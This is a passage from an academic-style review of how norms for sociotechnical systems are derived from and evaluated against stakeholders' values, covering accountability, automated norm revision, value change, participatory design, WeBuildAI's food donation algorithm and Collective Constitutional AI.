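The verdict depends on whether *V* is the values of the system's own stakeholders or those of another system. A hospital that puts privacy first may tell relatives nothing without the patient's consent, while another keeps families informed by default. Each can be ethical by its own values and unethical by the other's. Chopra and Singh also mention health systems that leave people uninsured because they were already ill. Critics of such a system may hold different values from the people who run it, or the two groups may share values that the norms serve badly. Evidence about results is more likely to persuade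 the people in charge if they share the critics' values.

An ethical system becomes unethical if its outcomes stop matching the chosen values and nobody corrects the norms.

Whoever applies the definition has to set a threshold, because outcomes align with values to a greater or lesser degree but the verdict is yes or no. If stakeholders disagree about *V*, the evaluator can combine their values or give a separate verdict for each group. The definition also lets the evaluator consider how a result came about, because Chopra and Singh's outcomes include every event that has occurred, such as a lie that keeps a patient calm.

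### When compliance and values come apart

Because the test ignores compliance, there are four possible combinations:

| | Outcome serves the values | Outcome harms the values |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone complies** | A nurse briefs her colleague in a side room and the patient arrives safely | A carmaker listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements, which no norm forbids |
| **Someone violates a norm** | A nurse gives a controlled drug without a prescription and saves a dying patient | A carmaker sells records of journeys without consent |

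Stricter enforcement might stop the sale of records, but stopping the eavesdropping requires a new norm. The nurse's case may be a reason to add an exception for emergencies.

A single case is weak evidence for changing a norm, though. A drunk driver who gets home safely has broken a norm without hurting anyone, but this is no reason to relax the law. Drink-driving laws protect people by lowering the risk of a crash, and nobody can judge that risk from one journey.

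### Checking results group by group

To judge outcomes, evaluators need an indicator for each value and each group of stakeholders. A hospital could measure patients' safety by counting how often the receiving nurse knew about a patient's allergies, and their privacy by counting how many people opened a record without being involved in the patient's care. It could also track nurses' unpaid overtime.

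Evaluators should assess outcomes for primary and secondary stakeholders separately, because software companies tend to hear mostly from their users. If Frank's agent publishes his uncle Harold's location, Frank may still give the app five stars, while Harold has no way to rate it because he doesn't use it.

An average can also hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose a hospital replaces a conversation about each transfer with a printed leaflet, and asks 200 patients before the change and 200 after it whether they understood why they were moving:

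| Patients who understood | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent in the hospital's language | 171 of 180 (95%) | 176 of 180 (98%) |
| Not fluent | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| All | 179 of 200 (89.5%) | 181 of 200 (90.5%) |

The overall figure improves, but the figure for patients who are not fluent gets worse. That group has only 20 people, so the drop from eight to five could easily be chance, and the hospital should talk to some of those patients before drawing conclusions.

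Woodgate and colleagues measured total experience in their berry-gathering simulations, but also inequality and the lowest individual experience, because pursuing the total alone can lead to unfair treatment of a minority. The two added measures are useful, but inequality can be low because everyone is doing equally badly, and neither measure shows who is badly off. A hospital would still need to break its results down by group.

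Even a full set of figures does not determine what the hospital should do. The leaflet slightly improves the total, but a hospital that gives priority to the worst-off would bring back the conversation, at least for patients who cannot read the leaflet. In *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) argue that designers should handle such dilemmas by systematically applying principles from moral philosophy. They call their perspective macro ethics because it addresses ethics through the governance of systems with many agents rather than the actions of single agents. Applying a principle systematically would make decisions more consistent, but the principles disagree here, so the hospital still has to choose between them or find an option that satisfies both, such as a leaflet in several languages.

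Some people are missing from the data. Patients who die or move away do not answer questionnaires, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. Evaluators have to seek these people out. The interviews with patients in Buckinghamshire revealed that some had not known they were about to move, which transfer records alone would probably not show.

Indicators can also stop tracking a value once people have a reason to improve the numbers. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. For example, hospitals could meet South Korea's 24-hour target for emergency departments by forcing patients out just before the limit. A hospital can reduce this problem by also checking measures that carry no reward, and by asking patients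 and staff how the numbers improved.

### Proof, simulation and measurement

Evaluators can examine a system before it runs by formal verification or simulation, or measure its results once it is running.

Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a property holds in every possible run of a model. For example, it could prove that no patient leaves without a briefing as long as everyone complies. Murukannaiah and colleagues want such tools to also account for stakeholders' value preferences. A tool might show that a phone agent always puts safety above privacy, so that it rings loudly whenever a relative calls. They would also examine how long a system keeps producing good results and how quickly it recovers from bad ones. Recovery matters because people can violate any norm, and a proof that assumes full compliance doesn't cover what happens when they do.

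Simulation shows what is likely to happen with particular kinds of people. Murukannaiah and colleagues imagine a phone user who travels for work and attends many meetings. A simulation could estimate how often the phone would disturb other people and how often those people would sanction the user.

Both methods depend on a model. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) notes that the formal models needed for verification are often feasible only for simple and fairly static systems. If agents can join freely, the designer does not know in advance how they will make decisions.

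Field measurement records what people do, but by the time the results are in, the system may already have harmed someone. It also doesn't show what would have happened under a different norm. If fewer patients are harmed after a hospital introduces a briefing rule, the reason may be that it hired more nurses that month. Introducing the rule on some wards first and comparing them with the others would help with both problems. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, similarly recommend trying new technology on a small scale, because introducing it on a large scale can be risky and hard to reverse.

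### Who has to explain the result?

When an outcome looks bad, someone should have to explain it. Chopra and Singh define accountability as a relationship in which one party may expect certain behaviour from another and may call on that party to explain what it did. They distinguish accountability from three things people often confuse with it.

**Traceability** means being able to find out who did what, and accountability doesn't always require it. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a leaked record even if nobody can trace the attacker, because the hospital had a duty to protect the record. If Alice gets Bob to open a record for her, the log shows only Bob, but Alice is still accountable for any norm she violated. Records of who did what still matter in practice, because without them it is hard to check whether an explanation is true.

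**A penalty** is a punishment for breaking a norm. Accountability also includes a duty to explain what one did. Suppose a nurse loses his bonus if he gives a controlled drug without a prescription. If accountability were only this penalty, the rule would let him choose between getting a prescription and giving up his bonus, and he would owe nobody an explanation after losing it. He might also know that nobody would punish him if he gave the drug to save a dying patient. The hospital would still be entitled to ask what he gave and why, and his answer might earn him praise.

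**Blame** is a judgement that can follow once someone has given their account. A person can be accountable for a bad result without being at fault.

Chopra and Singh hold that some principal should be accountable for questionable outcomes even if everyone complied with the norms. But they also treat accountability as inseparable from norms, and no norm in their example gives passengers a say in what the carmaker does with their conversations, so it is unclear who could demand an explanation for the eavesdropping. Stakeholders could address this by adopting a general norm that requires the carmaker to answer questions about any effect on passengers' privacy, including unforeseen effects.

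### A mortgage algorithm that broke no rule

Chopra and Singh use an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to show how a system can respond to a bad outcome. In the example, a financial company called Finn uses an algorithm to approve mortgages. The algorithm does not use race, but it increasingly approves white applicants and rejects black ones. A rejected applicant sues, and an investigation finds that the algorithm has been turning down creditworthy black applicants.

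In the design stage, stakeholders write norms and ask whether these serve everyone's values and whether anyone with a stake is missing from the discussion. Here, one norm bans discrimination in lending to serve the value of fair lending.

During **enactment**, principals act under the norms. The regulator calls Finn to account for the algorithm's results. In Chopra and Singh's version, the regulator finds that Finn used no criterion related to ethnicity, did not know what the algorithm would do and was not negligent. It clears Finn of wrongdoing because Finn broke no norm, but it can still conclude that the results are bad for fair lending.

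In the **adaptation** stage, stakeholders use what they have learned to change the system. The regulator proposes altering the non-discrimination norm to close the loophole. Finn must then modify its algorithm or risk violating the new norm. The regulator also proposes that financial companies monitor their results and report them quarterly. If the regulator were still unsure whether the results were unacceptable, it could introduce only the monitoring duty and decide about the rest later.

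The example simplifies American law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act can cover practices with a discriminatory effect even when nobody intended to discriminate, so a real company in Finn's position might have lost under the existing rules. The example still shows why a regulator should decide whether a norm needs to change separately from whether anyone is at fault. If the regulator could act only after finding someone at fault, the algorithm would go on rejecting the same people.

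If the regulator looked only at the gap in approval rates, a lender could close it by approving loans that some black applicants could not afford. So the quarterly reports should also cover the terms of the loans and how many borrowers later lose their homes.

Changing a norm is not always the right response. Chopra and Singh suggest asking whether the system lacks resources, and whether its norms are too weak or too strict. If nurses skip briefings because the night shift is understaffed, a harsher penalty is unlikely to help much. Good outcomes can also lead to changes. For example, if one model of driverless car handles an unforeseen situation better than others, regulators can add the relevant part of its control algorithm to the safety standards.

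### Letting a program adjust the penalties

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) automated part of the adaptation stage in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*. They simulated a two-lane ring road where a city council wants short journeys and few halted cars. The road has a speed limit, and drivers differ in how fast they like to go and how large a fine they are willing to pay. The program keeps the limit but changes the fine.

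It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, to learn how obeying the limit relates to the council's objectives. If *v* is the probability of a violation, the probability of meeting the objectives is

*P*(met) = *P*(met | obeyed) × (1 − *v*) + *P*(met | violated) × *v*

Suppose the road meets the objectives 90 per cent of the time when drivers obey the limit and 40 per cent of the time when they break it. If drivers break the limit a fraction *v* of the time, then *P*(met) = 0.9 − 0.5*v*. To reach 80 per cent, the council needs *v* to be at most 0.2.

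The program then looks for a fine that would bring violations close to this level. In one simulated population, fines of 0, 1, 2 and 3 leave at most 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent of drivers with a reason to speed. The program would try a fine of 2, because 25 per cent is closest to 20. It would then observe the traffic and adjust the fine again if necessary.

The researchers let the fine depend on traffic density and on whether an obstacle blocked part of the road. Four possible fines in each of four situations gave 256 combinations. The method described above needed an average of 4.98 steps to find a combination that met the target. A simpler method, which learned only whether more or fewer violations would help, needed 14.73. Three methods that did not use this information needed 92.39 on average, but one very slow method accounts for much of that figure, and the fastest needed 31.48.

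The experiment also showed that full compliance is not always best. In a society of mostly cautious drivers with a speed limit of 3 metres per second, only 10 of the 256 combinations met the target. When there was an obstacle and little traffic, they required 9 to 17 per cent violations.

A fine set so that some people still break the norm works like a price. With a fine of 2, the only drivers with a reason to speed are those willing to pay the most, whom Dell'Anna and colleagues call "BraveRich". They can pay the fine and don't have to explain themselves to anyone, which is the problem Chopra and Singh see in reducing accountability to a penalty. If traffic flows best when some cars go faster, the council could give every driver the same permission by raising the limit or allowing faster driving in particular situations.

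### Letting a program rewrite the rules

The 2022 work by Dell'Anna and colleagues revises the norms themselves. Each norm is a prohibition with a condition and a deadline, such as "a vehicle that enters the second kilometre may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh". An evaluator, who can be a person or a program, labels every recorded journey as good or bad for the system's objectives. The program then compares the labels with what the norm forbids:

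accuracy = (good journeys the norm allows + bad journeys it forbids) / all journeys

The program produces many variants of the norm by making its condition, prohibition or deadline broader or narrower, and selects the most accurate one. This works without information about why a journey was good or bad, which is useful because an objective such as "no collisions" depends partly on other drivers and the weather, so a norm cannot simply require a driver to achieve it.

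The researchers tested the method on a simulated 10-kilometre stretch of highway. A journey was good if the vehicle kept its carbon dioxide emissions below a threshold and took less than 450 seconds. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norms. In each of 100 simulations, the program started with a random speed norm and revised it after 1,500 journeys. Most of the original norms were too weak, and on average 44 per cent of all journeys were bad ones that the norm allowed. The average accuracy was:

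| Journeys used to test the norm | Original norm | Revised norm |
|---|---|---|
| The journeys used for the revision | 54% | 78% |
| Other journeys made under the same original norm | 53% | 78% |
| Journeys made with no norm in force | 50% | 59% |

The last row matters most because drivers behave differently when the rules differ, so a norm that fits the old behaviour well may fit new behaviour much worse. All three rows concern recorded journeys, so they do not show how traffic would flow once drivers responded to the revised norm.

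Dell'Anna and colleagues explain how the data can lead the program to revise a norm in the wrong direction. If a very low speed limit causes a traffic jam, every driver complies and every journey is bad. The program then has data only on bad journeys that the norm allows, so it can only make the norm stricter, although the council probably needs to relax it. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under several different norms, or under none.

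The program also searches only some of the possible revisions. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) proved that finding a minimal revision is NP-complete, so an exact search can be too slow for large cases.

A bigger problem with judging norms by values is that accuracy weights every journey equally. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a truck behaviour that coincides with a traffic jam on one trip in ten. A norm against it would forbid nine good trips for every bad one, so the program would tend to reject the norm. This is sensible for traffic jams, but the same calculation would count against a ban on drunk driving if most drunk drivers got home safely. When the harm is serious, the evaluator needs to give more weight to a bad outcome than to a needlessly forbidden trip.

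Whose values count also depends on the labels. In this test the labels reflected emissions and travel time, so noise for people living beside the road did not count. Stakeholders could instead label journeys separately for each group and compare the resulting norms. If a limit suited drivers but not residents, stakeholders would at least see the conflict before choosing.

### When the values change

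An outcome that once satisfied people can fall short because their values have changed. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. Van Der Weij and colleagues, who include van de Poel, distinguish five kinds of value change:

| Change | Example |
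|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technology |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Studies found that noise from wind turbines can affect neighbours' health |
| Priorities change | Car designers, who at first focused on occupants, now pay more attention to pedestrians and cyclists |
| The meaning of a value changes | People used to think of privacy more in terms of physical space, and now often think of personal data |
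| The specification of a value changes | The European Union outlawed battery cages, though animal welfare was not a new concern |

The last row describes a change in norms rather than values. Such a change may not happen by itself, even when a better norm is available. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* examines industrial biotechnology, where genetic safeguards could make work with modified organisms safer but had not changed companies' practices. The study suggests moving away from a compliance mentality, in which meeting the existing rules is enough.

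Whether new values emerge depends partly on the theory one uses. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, points out that Schwartz's theory allows the ten basic values to change in importance but does not allow new ones. Under that theory, sustainability might be a more specific form of universalism, which includes concern for nature. Either way, a team designing a power station has to meet a standard that earlier designers did not consider.

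Researchers also disagree about how quickly values change. Van de Poel cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who holds that people mostly form their values before adulthood, so a society's values change as one generation replaces another. Other studies have found that values changed after events such as the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. A survey of stakeholders' values could therefore stay accurate for decades or be out of date within a year, so it is safer to repeat it.

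Van der Weij and colleagues recommend monitoring values throughout a technology's life and designing it so that people can adjust it, for example by changing an app's settings or overriding an automatic thermostat. They also recommend designs that would still be good enough under different values, and suggest choosing the option with the best average score across several sets of values. However, an option that scores 9, 9 and 0 under three sets of values has a higher average than one that scores 5 under each, but it fails completely if people come to hold the third set.

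Measuring a change in values is difficult when people hide what they think. Van de Poel describes Cristina Bicchieri's work on pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone privately rejects a norm but follows it because each person believes the others support it. In several countries, fewer people approve of female genital cutting in surveys than its prevalence would suggest. Evaluators who inferred values from behaviour would wrongly conclude that such a norm serves the values of the people who follow it. They would get a better answer by asking people in private.

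Values can also change because people get used to a bad outcome. If passengers grew up with cars that listened to them, they might stop minding. By Chopra and Singh's definition, the system would then become ethical from the passengers' point of view, even though the carmaker had changed nothing. Van de Poel distinguishes why values change from whether the change is desirable, and says some changes may be moral regress. Evaluators who find that complaints have stopped should therefore ask why, and whether people had any real alternative.

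They should also check whose values have changed. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* describes a granddaughter who feels uncomfortable about monitoring her grandmother through a wearable device. She may later care more about reassurance and feeling connected, and check on her grandmother often. The device would then serve the granddaughter's values better, but the grandmother might still feel watched.

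## What do value sensitive design and participatory design contribute?

Value sensitive design and participatory design are traditions in technology design that also start from the people a system affects. In value sensitive design, designers study what those people value and build a technology that supports it. In participatory design, the people affected share in the decisions. Although neither tradition aims mainly to write norms, both address who takes part and what they are allowed to change, which formal methods often leave to whoever supplies the input.

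### Studying values in order to build something

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the mid-1990s, combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, a team works out whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, it studies those people through interviews, surveys or experiments. In a technical investigation, it examines how a technology's features help or hinder a value, or builds new features to support one. The team repeats these investigations, and the results of each can change the others.

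Friedman and colleagues give the example of cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. They first defined informed consent by five conditions: the user must receive the relevant information, understand it, be competent to decide, be free from pressure and have a clear chance to say no. They then checked five years of development in two web browsers against these conditions. In 1999, both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither explained what harm or benefit a cookie might bring.

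The team then altered a third browser, Mozilla, so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived. Tests during this work showed that consent can also fail when people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention and accept or refuse by rote. The team therefore added a sixth condition to its definition of consent, the value the software was meant to support: asking for consent must not distract people too much.

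Value sensitive design also makes designers declare their own values. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes the team that built UrbanSim, a simulation of how cities grow. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat economic development even-handedly, so they held regular reviews to check that the project kept this promise. Montes and Sierra's tax model had no such safeguard, although its designer alone decided what fairness meant.

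The survey describes value dams and flows, a method for handling conflicts between stakeholders. The team first drops any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly object, then favours the remaining options that many people like. Suppose 80 of 100 people like one option but 10 strongly object to it, while 60 like another and nobody objects. If the limit is 5 per cent, the team drops the first option and chooses the second. This protects a minority better than averaging does, but someone has to set the limit, and the method leaves no options if strong objections to every one exceed it.

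### Sharing the decisions

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s or 1970s, when workers helped plan their jobs and the technology they would use. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) trace it to labour organising and say it aims to equalise power between designers and the people affected. The two groups meet in workshops, where they tell stories, act out situations and make prototypes together.

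According to *Power to the People* (2022), large American companies in the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, adopted participatory design to get better office products faster and at lower cost, and participants did not have to benefit. A workshop can therefore look the same whether its purpose is to share power or to improve a product.

The two traditions compare with norm derivation as follows:

| | Value sensitive design | Participatory design | Norm derivation |
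|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Designers, after studying stakeholders' values | Designers and the people affected, together | Stakeholders in principle, but often whoever sets up the method |
| What they produce | A technology, sometimes with policies for its use | A technology, and often the working arrangements around it | A set of norms for roles |
| When stakeholders take part | When designers study values and test prototypes | Ideally throughout, including the choice of problem | When someone collects their values, and again when outcomes fall short |
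| How they check results | Studies of users and other people affected | Mainly the participants' own judgement | Proofs, simulations and measurements against each value |

Value sensitive design and participatory design differ least from norm derivation in what they produce, since a design project can address norms as well as technical features. In one project that Friedman, Hendry and Borning describe, a software company wanted its employees to share code and answer each other's questions. The designers considered both anonymous posting, which is a software feature, and whether managers would reward contributors in annual reviews, which is a matter for norms. The approaches differ more in how they check their results. Delgado and colleagues found that practitioners were anxious about how to validate participatory work at all.

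### Adding values to an agent-oriented method

In *A Value-Sensitive Approach to Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, Detweiler, Hindriks and Jonker (2010) tried to connect value sensitive design to Tropos, a software method that describes people by their goals. They applied both to a system for managing academic conferences, in which reviewers assess papers anonymously.

Tropos produced a tree of tasks. Managing the conference, for example, breaks down into getting papers, selecting them and printing the proceedings. Tropos can also record "soft goals" such as the quality of the conference. Interviews in the style of value sensitive design instead brought out how anonymity affects people's values. Some people said that it lets reviewers judge a paper without regard to academic rank, which serves equality. Others said it makes a reviewer's expertise hard to assess and lets people push their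 pet ideas, which harms transparency and accountability.

Detweiler and colleagues argue that modelling privacy as just another soft goal in Tropos would hide the difference between a moral wrong, such as exposing a reviewer's identity, and a disappointment, such as a mediocre conference. To tell a value from an ordinary goal, they propose that designers ask whether failing to meet the requirement would be morally wrong, whether meeting it would be morally good, and whether it leads to norms that people can violate. By this test, speed of transportation, which Chopra and Singh list among the values for driverless cars, would probably count as an ordinary goal.

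Detweiler and colleagues then add values to the Tropos diagrams and attach each to the people who hold it. In their example, the reviewers' privacy leads to a norm against sharing personal information, and the norm leads to a task of shielding reviewers' identities. This makes up for a weakness of value sensitive design, which identifies values but gives little help in turning them into specifications. However, the example derives no norm from some interviewees' concerns about accountability, and it does not address the conflict between accountability and privacy. They also leave the details of specifying norms to other work and do not test their proposal on a finished system.

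### Why agreeing on a value settles so little

Dutch decisions about water show why it can help to look at the values behind stakeholders' positions. Pigmans, Aldewereld and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Values*, mention a long dispute over a plan to flood the Hedwig polder, 299 hectares of reclaimed land, to make up for lost natural landscape. In another case, in the south of the country, authorities and farmers took decades to agree on how to protect a town from floods, and some of them refused to speak to each other directly.

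Pigmans and colleagues suggest that stakeholders often share a value but understand it differently, as with privacy in hospital records. Everyone wants water safety, but someone who thinks of it as preventing risk may want to forbid building on riverbanks, while someone who thinks of it as recovering quickly from a flood may prefer a rule about compensation. A person's history with the subject, including old quarrels, affects how they understand the value.

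Their model connects these individual conceptions and norms to a collective decision. An authority sets out a vision, such as no floods in urban areas, and a long process of meetings and negotiations turns it into an action that everyone involved must help carry out. A mediator can use the model to see where to look for common ground, but Pigmans and colleagues have not tested whether looking there shortens disputes. The model leaves out roles, so it doesn't show who would have to enforce a ban on building. It also assumes that people's values stay the same during the process. That may hold for something as broad as water safety, but priorities are less stable. A researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that many participants in a project on allocating resources had changed their priorities by the end.

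### Letting stakeholders' models vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors and has volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose what was convenient, and 20 per cent of recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to share the food more fairly, but fairer sharing could mean longer drives.

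Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year designing the algorithm with three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as one) and six donors. Fifteen of the 23 completed every individual session. All but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the researchers lacked their contact details and thought them too unfamiliar with how the service operated. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

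Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of imaginary recipients, who differed on up to eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. A program then learned how much weight the person gave each factor. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rule and could compare it with the learned model on new cases before choosing one. Ten of the 15 who chose preferred the learned model. One man thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices, so he kept his written rule even though it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent.

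How people were asked could also change their answers. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote rules, but paid more attention to travel time when she compared cases, because the cases reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model that reflected that work.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings by a Borda count. With *m* possible recipients, each model gives *m* − *k* points to the one it ranks in position *k*. Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. With three staff and eight recipients, one staff member had about five times the influence of one recipient.

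Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index) | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

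The algorithm did better on both fairness and distance, so the feared conflict between them did not appear. However, this was a simulation. It excluded recipients that were closed or could not handle the type of food, but Lee and colleagues do not describe checking whether a recipient would have refused a donation. In practice, a dispatcher would also choose from the algorithm's top twelve suggestions and could gradually return to choosing familiar recipients.

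The comparison also does not isolate the effect of participation. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 0.32, so almost any method that ignored the dispatchers' habits would have spread the food more evenly than they did. Measuring what the stakeholders added would require a second algorithm that experts designed without them.

The evidence that taking part changed people's opinions is stronger. All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, yet she still considered the algorithm fair. These participants had volunteered to take part and had a say in the algorithm, and an organisation that received less food under it might judge it differently.

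### A public constitution for a language model

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns from the comparisons.

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used the online platform Polis to vote on each other's statements about how the AI should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

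Moderators reduced the statements to 275, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant material. They rejected a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no way to report anything. That reason would not apply to an agent that can send emails.

Software then divided the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement received the score

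*P*(agree | first group) × *P*(agree | second group)

If everyone in the larger group supported a statement and everyone in the smaller group opposed it, the statement would win about 65 per cent of all votes but score 0. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85 per cent support in each group.

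About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
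| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant. Under the usual Elo formula, a 22-point gap means raters would prefer one model about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues also label this measure "harmfulness" in one place, so it is not certain which model raters preferred.

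The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. This fits the public's principles but may have other explanations. The test's questions do not contain enough information to answer, so a model that is quicker to say it cannot tell will look less biased. This model did refuse more often on political questions, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The experiment also had only one model for each constitution, so it cannot show whether another list of 95 ideas would have had the same effect.

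Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. In February 2025, *C3AI* (2025) still reported that no one had investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. The researchers also left it to the model, rather than the participants, to resolve conflicts between principles.

A later legal analysis, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), sees the public model's performance as a sign that alignment could become more democratic, and adds that people can read and debate a constitution more easily than the scattered judgements of paid raters. But it warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. That description doesn't fit the scoring formula well, because the formula gives each of the two groups something close to a veto. The warning does apply to minorities that the software doesn't detect. If 10 per cent of each group were disabled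 and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and enter the constitution.

### Consultation without power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use people's involvement to make a project look fair. They note that millions of people already take part in machine learning by labelling images or correcting errors, often without pay or without knowing it. Consultations tend to be short, and experts may ignore what people say in them, as can happen when a city requires workshops before it grants a building permit. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to ask for consent, pay people for their work, design each consultation for its context, and build long-term partnerships where they claim to pursue justice.

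Delgado and colleagues provide evidence on how common shallow participation is. They examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods:

| What stakeholders did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Gave input on the AI model itself | 8 |
| Took part throughout the project | 3 |
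| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

In 74 projects, the leaders chose who took part. The zero in the last row is partly a result of how the researchers found the papers. If stakeholders had persuaded a team to abandon AI, the project would probably not have appeared in a search for AI designs. The results in the other rows are harder to attribute to the search method.

In interviews, twelve researchers who wrote these papers explained why they had not done more. Companies set targets from the top, academics need to publish quickly, and participants have other commitments. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or replaces a more serious process. They ask teams to state in advance how much say people will have, rather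 than insisting that stakeholders control every project. This is a more reasonable standard because a team with little time can still meet it.

They also criticise the use of models that vote on people's behalf, as in the food donation project, because a model records someone's preferences at one moment and can go out of date. The alternative is to consult volunteers about every donation, which nobody has time for. Lee and colleagues let participants retrain their models during the study, which 13 did, and planned to explore letting people update their models later. Retraining would answer much of the objection if people kept doing it.

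The food donation participants had a lot of influence by the standards of the 80 projects. They set the weights in the algorithm and helped decide whose votes counted most, although the charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm. The American public had less influence, because it supplied and ranked the principles but the researchers chose the method, the cut-off and the wording of the final text.

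### What each approach lacks without the other

Without participation, a formal method can optimise for values that stakeholders do not hold. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. The volunteers' own models varied widely, and some gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member concluded that the charity had been hearing mostly from the volunteers who minded long drives. If a designer had entered the staff's assumption as the volunteers' value system, optimisation would not have exposed the mistake.

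Participation can also prompt people to reconsider their values before those values are built into a program. While writing his scoring rule, one volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and he decided that size should not matter. A program based only on his choices would have averaged the two preferences.

Participation without explicit norms has the opposite weakness, because people can spend months in workshops and leave with no claim on anyone. For example, patients may ask a hospital for a day's notice before moving to another ward, but they have a claim to it only once someone, such as the ward manager, commits to giving it. The hospital can then count how often patients get no notice. Writing the norm down also makes people decide how to handle exceptions, such as a patient who has to move at once. Explicit principles can still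 leave such questions open. No one checked which principles in the public constitution conflict, and it does not name who must answer to the public if the model ignores them.

The same approach could make consultation harder to fake. Before a workshop, the hospital could commit to answering every recommendation in writing by a certain date, and give patients' representatives the power to reopen the design if outcomes get worse. Patients would then know how much influence they had before they took part, and could hold the hospital to its commitments afterwards.

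## Does stakeholder agreement make a norm right?

A hospital can consult every patient, write down what it owes them and keep its word, yet still adopt a bad rule, because the people it consulted may want one. The methods for choosing norms by stakeholders' values depend on an argument that their designers rarely write out:

1. The stakeholders hold certain values, with certain priorities.
2. Of the available norms, this one promotes those values best.
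3. Therefore, the stakeholders ought to adopt it.

The first two statements are factual. They can be hard to establish, and Arrow's theorem limits how a group can combine its members' rankings, but surveys and simulations can provide evidence about both statements. The third statement is about what people ought to do. It doesn't follow from the first two without the further premise that a group ought to adopt whichever norm best promotes the values its members hold.

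If a policymaker banned adoption by same-sex couples in Albania because the program of Serramia and colleagues selected that norm, they would be assuming that stakeholder agreement makes a norm right. In a footnote, Serramia and colleagues describe morality as the codes of conduct that all rational people would adopt under certain conditions. A survey records what people think under their actual conditions, so it does not measure morality in this sense.

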